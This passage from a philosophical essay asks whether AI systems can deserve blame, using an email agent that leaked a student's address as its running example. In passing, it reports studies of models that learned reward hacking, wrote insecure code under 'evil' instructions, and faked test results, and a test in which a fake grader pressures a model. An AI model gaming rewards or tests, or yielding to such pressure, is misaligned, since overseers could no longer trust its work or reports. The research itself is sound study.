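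Herlau penalizes the agent for the fire only if its own action was a cause of it. Unsafe camping still counts as a cause even though the forest would have burned anyway, much as Frankfurt's Jones seems responsible even though Black would have ensured the same result. With this change, the agent learned to avoid causing the fire. But Herlau supplied a diagram of what could cause what and a rule for turning causes into penalties, so most of the moral thinking took place before training began, and the agent did not work out for itself why causing a fire matters.

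If a vehicle's owner blames the driver for a crash that faulty brakes caused, the driver can tell her about the brakes. Even if she doesn't believe him, he need not conclude that he drove badly. In training, however, a mistaken score changes an AI system's weights in the same way as a correct one, so a developer who wants training to allow for excuses has to account for them in the score.

### Teaching a learner that takes rewards literally

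People who reward and punish one another usually expect the other person to work out what they mean. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people expect the same of learners that only try to collect rewards. In its example, a woman wants her dog, Fido, to walk along a garden path and into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. Fido ends up indoors if he takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way", but if he only wants biscuits, he can get more by walking back and forth along the path and never going in.

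In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 virtual dogs take one step each and responded with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. For 36 of them, the responses contained at least one loop that a dog could repeat for a net reward. For the longer loops, the researchers relied partly on the participants' own views about whether a dog would accept, for example, two scoldings to get two praises. In a follow-up with 80 people, purely physical responses, such as a tap or a biscuit, and purely verbal ones produced nearly the same results.

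Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers had expected, but another 16 rewarded the dog whenever it was on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. Perhaps they wanted to teach it to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Whatever their aim, a dog that only wanted rewards would have had no reason to reach the house, since it could keep earning them by staying on the path.

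In later experiments, run in three versions with 180 participants each, people could see their teaching fail. They spent ten simulated days training a program that learned from their responses. Some of the programs maximised reward, while others treated each response as a clue to what the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but were much better at getting the second kind to complete the task. The programs that were best at maximising reward tended to be the hardest to teach. Simulated teachers who saved their rewards for the end of the path successfully taught every kind of program, so the task was possible for all of them.

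People kept giving the rewards that the programs were exploiting. In one version, they even gave larger rewards to the programs that could plan ahead. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, whom people had to guide to the bathroom without letting him walk mud onto the carpet.

These participants were teaching a cartoon figure a route, which is quite different from blaming somebody for a wrong. Still, the findings fit the idea that people treat punishment as a message. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that makes a point but leaves the wrongdoer no worse off to work as well as one that leaves them worse off. It is sensible to expect this of most adults, but not of the update rule. If users give the email agent a good rating every time it politely reports progress, training may produce an agent that sends a lot of progress reports.

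### When the instructions describe the misconduct

The instructions developers give a model during training may change what it learns from a reward. In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of models that had learned reward hacking during training. The misconduct could spread to other situations, but it spread less when the instructions had presented the hacking as acceptable in that setting.

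Two papers from the previous month, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, examine this approach more generally. In the one subtitled "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time" (2025), researchers trained models to write insecure code. This kind of training can make a model misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. But when the researchers trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the models rarely misbehaved in this wider way afterwards under ordinary instructions.

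The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), gives a rough mathematical explanation. The more strongly an instruction already brings out the bad behaviour, the less training has to add, so less carries over when the instruction is removed. The two-weight agent gives an idea of why. A reward of +1 for sending the address raises the weight for sending by 0.5 if the agent has a 50% chance of sending it, but by only 0.01 if an instruction has already made sending 99% likely.

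The models may have learned something cruder than what a child learns when her father praises her for a good bluff at cards. The praise doesn't make her a liar, because she understands that bluffing is allowed in the game. When the researchers later told the models "You are evil", the bad behaviour came back easily. It also came back to some degree after "You write insecure code", and even after "You write secure code". A system that had understood when misconduct was allowed would have no reason to misbehave when told to write secure code. It seems more likely that training had tied the behaviour to certain cues, including any mention of writing code.

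### Four ways to correct a system

Suppose the email agent has sent the student's address to the stranger, and the head of the group complains. "Correcting" the agent could mean any of four things.

| Correction | What changes | How long it lasts | Does the system that did wrong learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The weights | Until later training alters them | The updated version does, but copies with the old weights don't |
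| A reproach in one conversation | The text from which the model produces its next reply | Until the conversation ends or the software drops the reproach | Only within that conversation |
| A stored memory | A note that the software adds to later conversations | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | The model doesn't, but the model together with its notes does |
| Replacement by a new model | Which model does the job | As long as the new one stays in use | No |

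Further training makes the deepest change, but it comes after the system has acted. In a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin points out that the program ordinarily updates the weights after the system has produced its output, so the reward makes no difference to how the system processed that input. This leaves open whether a penalty could feel bad to a system, but on this description the version that sent the address never encounters the penalty for sending it. Its successor just has different weights. The developer may also have trained the successor on thousands of invented requests for addresses, without including this one. Any other customer's agent that still runs on the old weights is as likely as before to give an address away.

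When someone reproaches an AI system in conversation, by contrast, the model processes the complaint itself, including any reasons in it. If the head of the group writes that the student has moved to get away from a stalker, the agent may refuse the stranger's next request and also stop forwarding old emails that mention where the student lives. This looks more like how people learn from blame than anything in the update rule does. But a later conversation may start without the complaint. Butlin describes a similar technique, algorithm distillation, which uses numerical rewards. The model receives a record of its earlier actions and rewards as part of its input and can use it to choose its next action.

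A stored memory carries the lesson over to later conversations. After the complaint, the software might save the note "Never give out a student's address without permission" and show it to the model each morning. This works as long as the model gets the note and follows it. Whether the agent has learned anything depends on what counts as the agent. The weights haven't changed, so deleting the note brings back the old behaviour. But people also rely on reminders, and we wouldn't usually say that a forgetful doctor had learned nothing from a mistake just because she now uses a checklist. The doctor usually remembers why she has the checklist, though, while the model may have only the rule.

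Replacing a model is closer to dismissing an employee than to reforming one. The company withdraws the old model and uses another, which may be safer because the developer has learned from the incident. The new model may also learn some of the lesson if its training text includes reports of what its predecessor did. But the old model hasn't improved, and if someone puts it back into service, it will behave as before.

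These differences matter for forward-looking accounts of blame. Schlick, for example, thought the responsible person was the one in whom a new motive could make a difference. Once a developer has fixed a model's weights, a penalty cannot change the running copy, although a reproach might change it briefly. Butlin argues that such a system can still be an agent after it stops learning, because its earlier learning explains what it does. If he is right, an AI system could act and cause harm when it can no longer learn from penalties.

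### Does the system want the reward?

The update rule in reinforcement learning doesn't require the system to want a high score in the way a dog wants biscuits, although textbooks often give that impression by describing the process as learning to maximise reward. The score of −1 determined which way the email agent's weights moved. When the next request arrives, the agent chooses using those weights, and it can do so without any concept of a score.

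Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people mostly want things like food, sex and company, and many use contraception. In the same way, training a chatbot for good ratings might produce a system that aims to help people, one that aims to please them, or one with a set of habits and no overall aim. If all of these earn the same ratings in training, the developer cannot tell from the ratings which one training has produced, and high ratings are not evidence that the system was aiming for them.

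In a talk about humans, de Font Reaulx describes a related puzzle. Reward is supposed to be a simple signal that drives learning and also something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve, but it isn't obvious that one thing can be both.

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning gives systems goals in a limited sense. Many reinforcement learners take sequences of actions, and training can credit a reward to the earlier actions that made it possible. A system may therefore learn to make a move in a computer game that gains no points now but makes it possible to gain many later. The move's contribution to later reward helps explain why the system makes it, and Butlin thinks this is enough for the system to have a goal and count as an agent. But he says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. A system could meet his conditions without having any thought about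 reward.

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes further for systems that use a model of their environment to look ahead, and argues that they may reasonably be said to act for reasons. These reasons need not be moral. A program that looks ahead to see which move wins the most points is acting for a reason of some kind, just as the thief was when he left the wallet alone because a policeman was in the carriage.

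Other philosophers treat reward as part of what the agent cares about. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function, the rule that assigns its rewards, favours cheese over grapes. The agent might choose grapes by mistake, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always choose cheese. It can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function also determines what counts as success in its learning. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does. He adds that the same would be true of humans if we are built this way, which he regards as an open question.

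Sripada's argument works best for an agent that still uses the reward function to decide what to do, and a trained model may not. Suppose the cheese was always next to the grapes during training, and the model's weights came to favour grapes. After training, the model could choose grapes over cheese knowingly and not by mistake, because its aims are no longer the ones its developer rewarded. Sripada could correctly reply that the model did not choose the training that made it favour grapes, but this brings his argument closer to the older worries about determinism that he hoped to avoid.

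A system could still come to want reward. Before its reward training starts, a language model has usually been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and about machines that pursue them. If it sometimes reasons about how to get a high score, and the resulting answers do score well, the update rule will make such reasoning more common. A simple rule can also produce a complicated system, including one that plans ahead to get reward. Whether a particular model pursues reward is therefore an empirical question.

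Reward hacking alone doesn't show whether a system is pursuing the score. A coding system that writes the test results into its program might be doing so, or it might have learned that making tests pass is the job. A more revealing test would be to let the system choose between finishing the task with no score and getting the score with the task unfinished. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of how rewarding misbehaviour affects models that have been trained to have a particular character, contains test messages that come close to this. In one message, a man called John claims to be a grader who gives low scores to cautious answers. Other versions rephrase the message, change the name to Maria, or add that John is off duty and isn't scoring the conversation.

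A model that gives in to John only when he is scoring is taking the score into account. If it gives in just as readily when he is off duty, the wording alone may trigger the behaviour. If it resists Maria, it may have learned to respond only to John's name. Even the first result wouldn't show why the score affects the model, which might be pursuing the score for its own sake or might have learned that pleasing graders is part of being a good assistant.

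### What an apology is evidence of

When the head of the group complains, the email agent will probably apologise. It may write that it is very sorry, that it should have protected the student's privacy, and that this will never happen again. If a colleague wrote this, it would be some evidence that she understood what she had done, felt bad about it, and meant to act differently. She could be faking all of this, but she would normally remember the next day that she had apologised.

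The agent's apology is good evidence that it processed the complaint, since the reply fits what the head of the group wrote, but it is weak evidence of anything more. The training text contains many apologies that follow complaints, and people who rate chatbots may well prefer a polite apology to an argument. A model could learn to apologise from either the text or the ratings without having anything like remorse.

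A user can test an agent's apologies by accusing it of something it didn't do, such as sending an address it never sent. If it apologises just as warmly as it does for a real mistake, its apologies are weak evidence that it did wrong. The user could also show the agent a record of another system's mistake and present it as the agent's own. If the agent apologises for that too, it is responding to the text in front of it and has no separate memory of what it did. In a more informative apology, the agent would identify the message that revealed the address, explain why the stranger shouldn't have had it, and point out that the old email in the archive also contains the address. This would be evidence that the agent can recognise the mistake and apply the lesson to a similar case, at least for the rest of the conversation.

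The agent's promise never to repeat the mistake is the least reliable part of its apology. If the agent keeps no memory between conversations, it will start the next one without the promise. The head of the group can test whether the promise has any effect by sending a similar request in a new conversation. If the agent refuses, she would still need to check whether it would have refused before the apology, because it might have refused anyway. To prevent a repeat, she will do better to save a note, restrict the agent's access to the address book, or ask the developer to change the model.

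## Could an AI system deserve blame?

Even after preventing a repeat, the head of the research group might wonder whether the email agent deserved blame for giving out the student's address. Schlick's theory makes it too easy to say yes, since it implies that the dog that stole the chop was responsible too. Philosophers who think AI systems could be blameworthy mostly argue in other ways. Some argue from the example of companies, which people blame even though companies feel nothing. Others appeal to a kind of blame that involves neither resentment nor punishment.

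### If a company can be responsible

In 1987 the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the ferry company was sloppy at every level, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, takes this case from the philosopher Philip Pettit and argues that a company can itself be responsible, over and above its members. He then extends the argument to AI systems:

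1. Some organised groups are agents. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing beliefs and goals to them, and they could hardly explain it otherwise. This gives us provisional grounds for thinking that firms really have beliefs and goals.
2. An agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs to do so, and controls which option it takes.
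3. Some companies meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back.
4. Agency can exist in a brain, a computer or an organisation of people, so nothing in principle prevents an AI system from meeting the same conditions.

None of the conditions mentions consciousness. List also avoids arguing that an AI system must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which neither a human nor the hurricane is responsible.

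In 2021, List thought that many existing AI systems pursued goals but were still far from making moral judgements, and he did not claim that any of them met his conditions. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) argues that we have good reason to see many current systems as agents with beliefs and desires, because describing only their algorithms would leave out much of what they can do. Even if he is right, these systems would be agents only in the sense that dogs are.

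One objection is that companies can answer for themselves only because they contain people. When a customer complains to a bank, somebody there reads the letter and understands her point, but an AI system has nobody inside it to do this. List replies that responsibility depends on whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, and that another mechanism could make a machine do the same. That may be true, but the example of companies shows at most that a group of conscious people can be responsible as a group. Others doubt even this, and Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups exist at all.

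### A taxi that runs a man over

In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) argue that some current and near-future AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, which concerns what an agent's conduct expresses about the agent. Blaming an agent in this sense means judging it badly, for example as ruthless, and disapproving of what it did. It doesn't require resentment or imply that the agent deserves to suffer.

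Their main example involves two taxi drivers. Travis is a human who cares only about profit and has learned that breaking traffic rules is profitable when nobody is watching. On a dark, narrow lane, he finds a man lying in the road. He can't drive around him, stopping would take time, and his passengers are busy talking, so he runs the man over. Tesber, a self-driving taxi, has the same goal, has learned the same lesson, and does the same thing. If Travis is blameworthy because he is indifferent to the man's life, Tesber seems blameworthy too, unless "indifferent" is only a metaphor when applied to a machine.

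Altehenger and colleagues use a principle from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder to show that blaming Tesber is more than a metaphor. An agent is blameworthy for an act if it did the act because it wants something bad for its own sake, or because it lacks a desire for something good, such as not killing people. Tesber clearly lacks that desire, since it pursues only profit on the road. They still have to show that Tesber can have desires at all and that lacking this one explains what it did.

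Whether Tesber can want anything depends on what wanting is. On one common view, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you think will bring it about. Tesber would then want profit, since it is disposed to do whatever it calculates will bring profit. A related view requires an inner state whose function is to produce such behaviour, and design or learning can give a state that function. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that you want something if your learning system treats it as a reward. When Louis makes the right dance step and his partner smiles, the smile makes him more likely to repeat the step, and on their view this is what it is for him to want people to smile at him. It is harder to show that Tesber wants anything if wanting involves a disposition to feel pleasure, but Altehenger and colleagues answer that nobody yet knows which physical systems can feel.

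They also have to show that something missing can explain an act. Crops may fail because the rains didn't come. It would be odd to say the crops failed because aliens didn't arrive and give every creature eternal life, even though that would have saved them. The difference is that rain was a realistic possibility. Tesber's designers could easily have given it a desire not to kill, so the lack of that desire explains the man's death much as the lack of rain explains the failed crops.

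Tesber is imaginary, and its only goal is profit. The argument is harder to apply to a language model. The email agent is disposed to finish its tasks, so on the common view it may have desires. But on Arpaly and Schroeder's view, a desire depends on a learning system that responds to rewards, and the agent's weights stay fixed while it works. On their view, it might have had desires during training but none when it sent the address.

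The comparison with rain also has awkward consequences. Altehenger and colleagues use it to explain why toddlers and dogs are not blameworthy, since biology prevents them from having sophisticated desires, such as the desire to avoid killing people. But if a psychopath's brain made it equally impossible for him to care about killing, he would escape blame for the same reason. Several of the philosophers they rely on think psychopaths are blameworthy in this sense. By the same reasoning, Tesber would be less blameworthy if its designers had made its goals harder to change, which seems irrelevant to how ruthless it is.

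Altehenger and colleagues add that it would not be so bad if toddlers did turn out to be blameworthy, because this kind of blame doesn't justify punishing anyone. That makes their conclusion easier to accept but also more modest. Their argument doesn't show that it would be fitting to resent Tesber or expect it to apologise.

### Moral understanding without feeling

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot be morally responsible because they cannot feel. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz thinks algorithms are similar because they can do some of what moral agents do without experiencing anything. She argues that you have to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. An algorithm might have a list of values weighted by importance, but Véliz holds that something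 that doesn't feel cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

The email agent may be able to write that a student with a stalker would be terrified if a stranger got her address. If Véliz is right, the agent doesn't know what terror is, so it doesn't really understand why sending the address is wrong.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that people blame companies, which have no experiences of their own. But Véliz could say that companies get their understanding from the people in them. Courtenage mentions a similar view, that a group can be responsible only if it has human members who are aware of doing wrong.

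A better reply is that people can respond to harms they have never felt. People born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that it is wrong to burn someone. Véliz could answer that they have felt fear or grief and can work out from this why pain matters. The example therefore leaves open whether someone could understand harm without ever having felt anything.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness. She imagines an extraterrestrial called TJ, who speaks English and gets on with people. Scientists don't yet understand TJ's insides, and TJ's brain may turn out to be made of gummy worms. To find out whether TJ is a moral agent, Semler thinks we should ask which capacities moral agency requires and then check whether TJ has them. Véliz could accept this method and insist that feeling is one of the required capacities. They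 disagree about whether anything could recognise and respond to moral reasons without feeling.

Semler nevertheless concludes that existing language models and reinforcement learners are not moral agents. In her view, they have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally, and they have very little of the moral competence that responsibility requires. List, by contrast, claims that many current systems have beliefs and desires. They disagree about more than definitions, because Semler thinks current systems lack minds even on a view close to List's, that having a mind means behaving in ways best explained by beliefs and desires. She thinks they also fail on the view that a mind requires the right internal representations. But she finished her thesis in January 2025, and developers have built more capable agents since then.

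Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their acts. On this view, a future system could act wrongly without being blameworthy. People could then judge, without resenting the system, that it should not have given out the address. They would not make that kind of judgment about a storm.

### What cannot suffer

In *Killer Robots* (2007), a paper about autonomous weapons, Robert Sparrow argued that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. We can switch the machine off or take it apart, but this would count as punishment only if it made the machine suffer.

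Courtenage thinks this is too narrow a view of punishment. Courts fine companies and customers boycott them, although a company has no conscious experience. Sparrow's defenders can say that a fine works because it hurts people, such as shareholders who lose money and managers who lose bonuses. If a court fined the email agent, somebody else would have to pay.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability in a civil service depends on people who respond to rewards and penalties. People respond partly because they can suffer. They dread prison, for example, because they don't want to spend years of a short life in a cell. An AI system with no such concerns would have no reason of its own to fear a penalty, though its developer could train it to act as if it feared one.

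A stronger reply to Sparrow is that someone can be blameworthy even when nobody can punish them. People blame the dead, and Altehenger and colleagues point out that someone can call a person cruel while doubting that anyone ever deserves punishment. Sparrow's argument may therefore show that machines cannot deserve punishment without showing that they cannot deserve any kind of blame. The argument is still a problem for the view that a machine could deserve blame in a sense that includes deserving to feel guilty, because a machine that cannot suffer cannot feel guilty.

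### Blame between people who can hurt each other

Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant, in *Find the Gap* (2024), think that philosophers have worried too much about whether anyone understands and controls what AI systems do. Research in cognitive science suggests that people also have limited insight into their own conduct and control over it. Vallor and Vierkant see promise in theories like Vargas's, which justify blame by how it helps people become better agents. But they think AI systems differ from people in that humans are vulnerable to these systems, which are not vulnerable in return.

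This matters because people usually blame one another within relationships where each has something to lose. When the owner of the house reproaches the driver, he may lose her good opinion, and she may learn that he doesn't care what she thinks of him. The student whose address the agent gave away could be in danger, but the agent risks nothing by upsetting her, and it would keep answering email the same way if she never forgave it.

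But some people are nearly invulnerable too. A dictator like JoJo may not fear his victims or care what they think of him, and this hardly makes him less blameworthy. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that he belongs to a species whose members depend on one another, and that blame exists because of this general dependence. But that would only explain what sustains the practice of blame, and they would need a further argument to show that a particular invulnerable agent is exempt.

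It may also be possible to make a system sensitive to blame without making it able to suffer. Courtenage suggests that a boycott translates customers' anger into a form a company can react to. Similarly, an AI system could lose access to people's mailboxes whenever they stopped trusting it. If it had aims of its own that depended on their trust, it would have something to lose, at least in the sense that its plans could fail. Whether this is enough depends on whether the system would have to feel the failure.

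### Who made the promise?

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that statements and promises by chatbots raise a special problem, because a promise creates an obligation to a particular person. If a friend promises to mow your lawn and doesn't, you are the one who can complain. Löhr imagines a digital assistant that finds a lasagne recipe for the wrong number of people, forgets that the user is a vegan, and promises to find a better one. If it fails again, the user will feel entitled to complain to the assistant, though it doesn't seem able to owe anyone anything.

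Some philosophers say that the chatbot's owner is the one speaking. Löhr rejects this. He thinks that either chatbots don't really make promises, and we have no proper words for what they do, or we need a broader notion of responsibility that includes them. He prefers the broader notion, but the other option may have fewer drawbacks than he thinks. People use parking machines that print "Thank you" without supposing that the machines are grateful, and they could learn to treat a chatbot's promise as an often unreliable prediction about what it will do.

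Even with a broader notion of responsibility, it would be unclear what had made an AI system's promise, because at least three things could be the agent. When a person breaks a promise, the same human being made it, broke it and hears the complaint.

The agent could be the model, meaning the weights. They still exist after the conversation ends, and a developer can retrain them. But they do nothing until somebody runs them, and the same weights may be used in thousands of conversations at once. The model may be keeping someone's address private in one conversation and revealing an address in another. It would be odd to call the model both careful and careless on that basis, though we might judge it by how often it does each.

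The target of blame could instead be the running copy that handled the stranger's message. That copy sent the address, but it may have stopped running seconds later. If the head of the group complains in a new conversation the next morning, she is talking to a different copy, which didn't send anything. Blaming it would be a little like blaming a man for what his identical twin did, although the two copies have the same weights and may also have the same notes.

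Or the agent could be the character that the model plays, such as a polite secretary with certain priorities. This seems closest to what users have in mind when they complain. A character can last through many conversations, and a developer may keep it while replacing the model. But then the new model would seem to inherit blame for an email that the old one sent. And if the user's instructions created the character, she may be blaming something she made herself.

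Each answer fits some theories better than others. If blame is supposed to improve its target, the target should be whatever can learn, which may be the model in further training or the model together with its notes. If blame responds to what an agent cares about, the character is a better candidate, provided it has stable priorities. If blame is justified because wrongdoers deserve it, the target should presumably be whatever did the wrong, which suggests the running copy. The law could choose one of these by registering AI systems, as it registers companies, but that would only determine whom to sue.

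### Agents whose values someone else chose

Even if an AI system understood moral reasons and kept the same identity over time, its developer would still have shaped its values. Some philosophers think this alone would rule out blame, drawing on thought experiments about manipulated humans.

Pereboom's best-known argument uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum thinks about what to do, acts on his own desires without compulsion, and would respond to different reasons.

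| Case | What made Plum reason selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain while he is deciding |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | Strict training in his home and community shaped him when he was too young to resist |
| 4 | Ordinary causes that determine everything in his world |

Most people will say that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to change this verdict, so Plum doesn't deserve blame in the last case either, and neither does anyone else if determinism is true.

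Philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism can reply in two ways. They can look for a difference between the cases, for example that Plum in the first case is hardly an agent because other people are steering his thoughts. Or they can argue, as Michael McKenna does, that if an ordinary person whose actions are determined may be responsible for killing someone, and the cases don't differ, then a manipulated Plum may be responsible too.

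Mele describes two characters whose cases suggest that responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have their values. Chuck has spent years making himself into a ruthless killer. Sally is exceptionally kind until a team of psychologists brainwashes her overnight and gives her values like Chuck's. The next day she kills her neighbour and is glad she did. Mele thinks Sally isn't responsible for the killing, although Chuck would be responsible for a similar one. The brainwashing bypassed Sally's ability to assess and change her values, and she cannot get rid of the new ones.

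In another of Mele's cases, a goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She puts together a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man called Ernie who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up to be thoughtful and self-controlled, and he decides for himself to do exactly what Diana planned. Anyone who thinks Ernie isn't responsible has to explain how he differs from other people in a deterministic universe. Mele presents this as a serious challenge but doesn't conclude that determinism rules out responsibility.

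Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä applied these ideas to machines in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). Engineers choose a robot's goals and values, and the robot cannot get rid of them. Hakli and Mäkelä conclude that robots are like manipulated people and so are not fit to be held responsible. They apply this to every robot, however intelligent, because being designed is part of what it is to be a robot. They also deny that groups can be responsible, so they would reject the starting premise of List's argument from companies.

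Courtenage develops a similar objection. If somebody secretly limits what a man can do, but the man chooses a harmful act he wants to do, he may still be responsible for it. This does not apply if they control what he wants, so that he cannot even think of doing anything but harm. Courtenage thinks a machine's design controls it in the second way. He exempts companies from this objection because their choices depend on human members who can choose freely. He also exempts any future machine whose design is abstract enough to leave it enough freedom.

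Altehenger and colleagues answer that the manipulation cases are about whether someone deserves harmful blame. They claim only that it can be correct to judge an AI system as ruthless and disapprove of it. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless.

This answer works better for Tesber than for Sally. It seems wrong to call Sally a cruel person on the morning of the murder, because she was kind until the day before and the cruelty came from somebody else. Tesber had no earlier character for its designers to destroy. A chatbot can resemble either. If training made it dishonest, it is like Tesber, because it has never had any other character. If it is normally honest and a user instructs it to play a swindler, its lies are more like Sally's crime.

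### Does upbringing do the same to people?

Nobody chooses their first values. Altehenger and colleagues compare the desires a designer gives a system to those a baby inherits, since both can later learn new ones. List points out that parents do a great deal to shape their children, yet an adult is a separate agent, and we don't normally hold parents responsible for what their adult children do. List adds that judges don't require a defendant to have controlled everything that formed his character, because then nobody would ever be guilty.

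The comparison is a good answer to the claim that no designed agent could be responsible. But parents have much less power than developers. They cannot choose a child's temperament or keep her away from friends and teachers who disagree with them, and they get only one attempt. A developer can train many versions of a model, discard those that behave badly, and keep adjusting the rest. If parents could restart their daughter's childhood until she grew up to vote as they do, many people would doubt that her vote was her own, even if she gave good reasons for it.

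Children can also reject what their parents taught them. A girl whose parents are racist may meet people who change her mind, and by thirty her views may owe more to her own thinking than to her parents. A model with fixed weights may accept a criticism of its values in one conversation and show no trace of it in the next. A developer could build a system that revises its values in response to experience, so the comparison with upbringing is weaker for current systems than for some possible future ones.

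In another respect, developers have less control than the manipulators in the thought experiments. Pereboom's neuroscientists make Plum selfish, and Diana plans exactly what Ernie will do, but a developer whose coding system learns to fake its test results didn't want it to do that. If manipulated people escape blame because somebody else was using them to carry out a plan, this excuse doesn't apply to misconduct that nobody planned. The design objection would then be weaker when training goes wrong than when a system does what its developer wanted.

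Pereboom would not accept this. He argues that it would make no difference if Plum were manipulated by a machine that had formed by chance instead of by neuroscientists, because causes beyond Plum's control would still have produced the act. But this applies to humans as much as to AI systems. If Pereboom is right, the head of the group doesn't deserve blame in Pereboom's sense either, and design gives no special reason to exempt machines. Anyone who wants to exempt only machines must point to another difference from people, such as how precisely the developer chose the machines' values or how little the machines can revise those values. Both are matters of degree, so the design objection cannot rule out every AI system merely because someone designed it.

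### A current system and a future one

The table compares the email agent with a possible future system. The email agent uses a language model with fixed weights and keeps notes between conversations. The future system would respond to moral reasons in a wide range of new situations, learn from reproach over many years, and revise its own aims, but nobody would know whether it could feel.

| Theory | The email agent | The future system |
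|---|---|---|
| Schlick and Smart | The model is responsible if a penalty can improve it, but the running copy hardly qualifies | Responsible |
| Vargas | Responsible only if it could detect and respond to what was wrong with sending the address, which is uncertain | Responsible |
| Jefferson | Probably not responsible, since reproach has little lasting effect on how it understands moral reasons | Responsible |
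| Fischer and Ravizza | Probably not responsible, since there is little evidence that it sees itself as an agent in the right way | Responsible if it also takes responsibility for how it makes decisions |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Possibly blameworthy, if it has desires and a missing concern for the student explains what it did | Blameworthy when its wrongs come from what it wants or fails to want |
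| List | Not responsible unless it can make moral judgements and act on them | Responsible if it also has the information and control it needs |
| Véliz | Not responsible | Not responsible unless it can feel |
| Desert-based accounts | No good evidence that it understood enough to deserve blame | Depends on whether something can deserve blame without being able to feel guilty |
| Pereboom, on basic desert | Not responsible | Not responsible, and humans aren't either |

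Developers could try to build much of what separates the two systems, such as a lasting memory or the ability to revise aims, but they may have good reason not to. A system that can reject its developer's values for good reasons might also reject them for bad ones, and by then the developer would have less power to correct it.

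## What happens when people blame machines anyway?

When the head of the research group finds out about the student's address, she may shout at the email agent, whether or not any theory of responsibility justifies it. This is harmless if her anger fades. It does damage if it draws attention away from a company that could have prevented the harm, or if somebody who did little wrong is blamed because the machine cannot be held responsible.

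### What blame could still do

Hannah Altehenger and Leonhard Menges, who helped argue that the ruthless taxi Tesber could be blameworthy, also think that blaming AI systems may make sense even if no AI system is ever blameworthy. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* (2024), they start from the useful functions that blame serves between people. They argue that if blame would still serve enough of these functions when directed at a machine, we have some reason to blame machines, though other reasons may outweigh it.

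They give up on retribution, the idea that blame makes the guilty suffer as they deserve, because they doubt that such suffering is good and that blame could hurt an AI system. To harm something, you have to cause it pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. Current systems probably feel nothing. Even if these systems have desires, few are likely to have one that blame would frustrate, whereas most people want others to think well of them.

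Blame also starts conversations. If you blame a friend for a cruel joke, she can explain herself or ask you to forgive her. Altehenger and Menges thought that the AI systems of the time could not take part in such a conversation, because they could not explain their decisions. But people also learn from discussing the crimes of slaveholders and Nazis, who are dead and cannot answer. In the same way, pedestrians could talk to one another about a self-driving car that gives more weight to getting its passengers home quickly than to the people crossing the road.

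The pedestrians also protest when they condemn the car. They assert that their safety matters, whether or not the car can understand them. They also show other people what they value. For example, if a robot waiter served white customers first, a customer who objected would show the people it ignored that she was on their side.

Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. Altehenger and Menges use the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If Stevens drew up the staff plan carelessly, his employer might give the job to someone else. If an AI system drew up the plan and then neglected it to hunt for bargains online, the household would stop relying on the system too. They compare this to donors who give less to a charity that has misused their money, and to owners who no longer want to play with a pet that has hurt them.

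The last comparison supports Altehenger and Menges less than they want. People also stop relying on a kettle that keeps blowing the fuse, without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the AI system makes decisions and had met the household's standards before it broke them. That difference is real, but the household would replace the system or the kettle for much the same reason. As for protest and signalling, the pedestrians could achieve both by blaming the company that chose the car's priorities. The comparison with condemning slaveholders is also weak, because slaveholders did wrong themselves.

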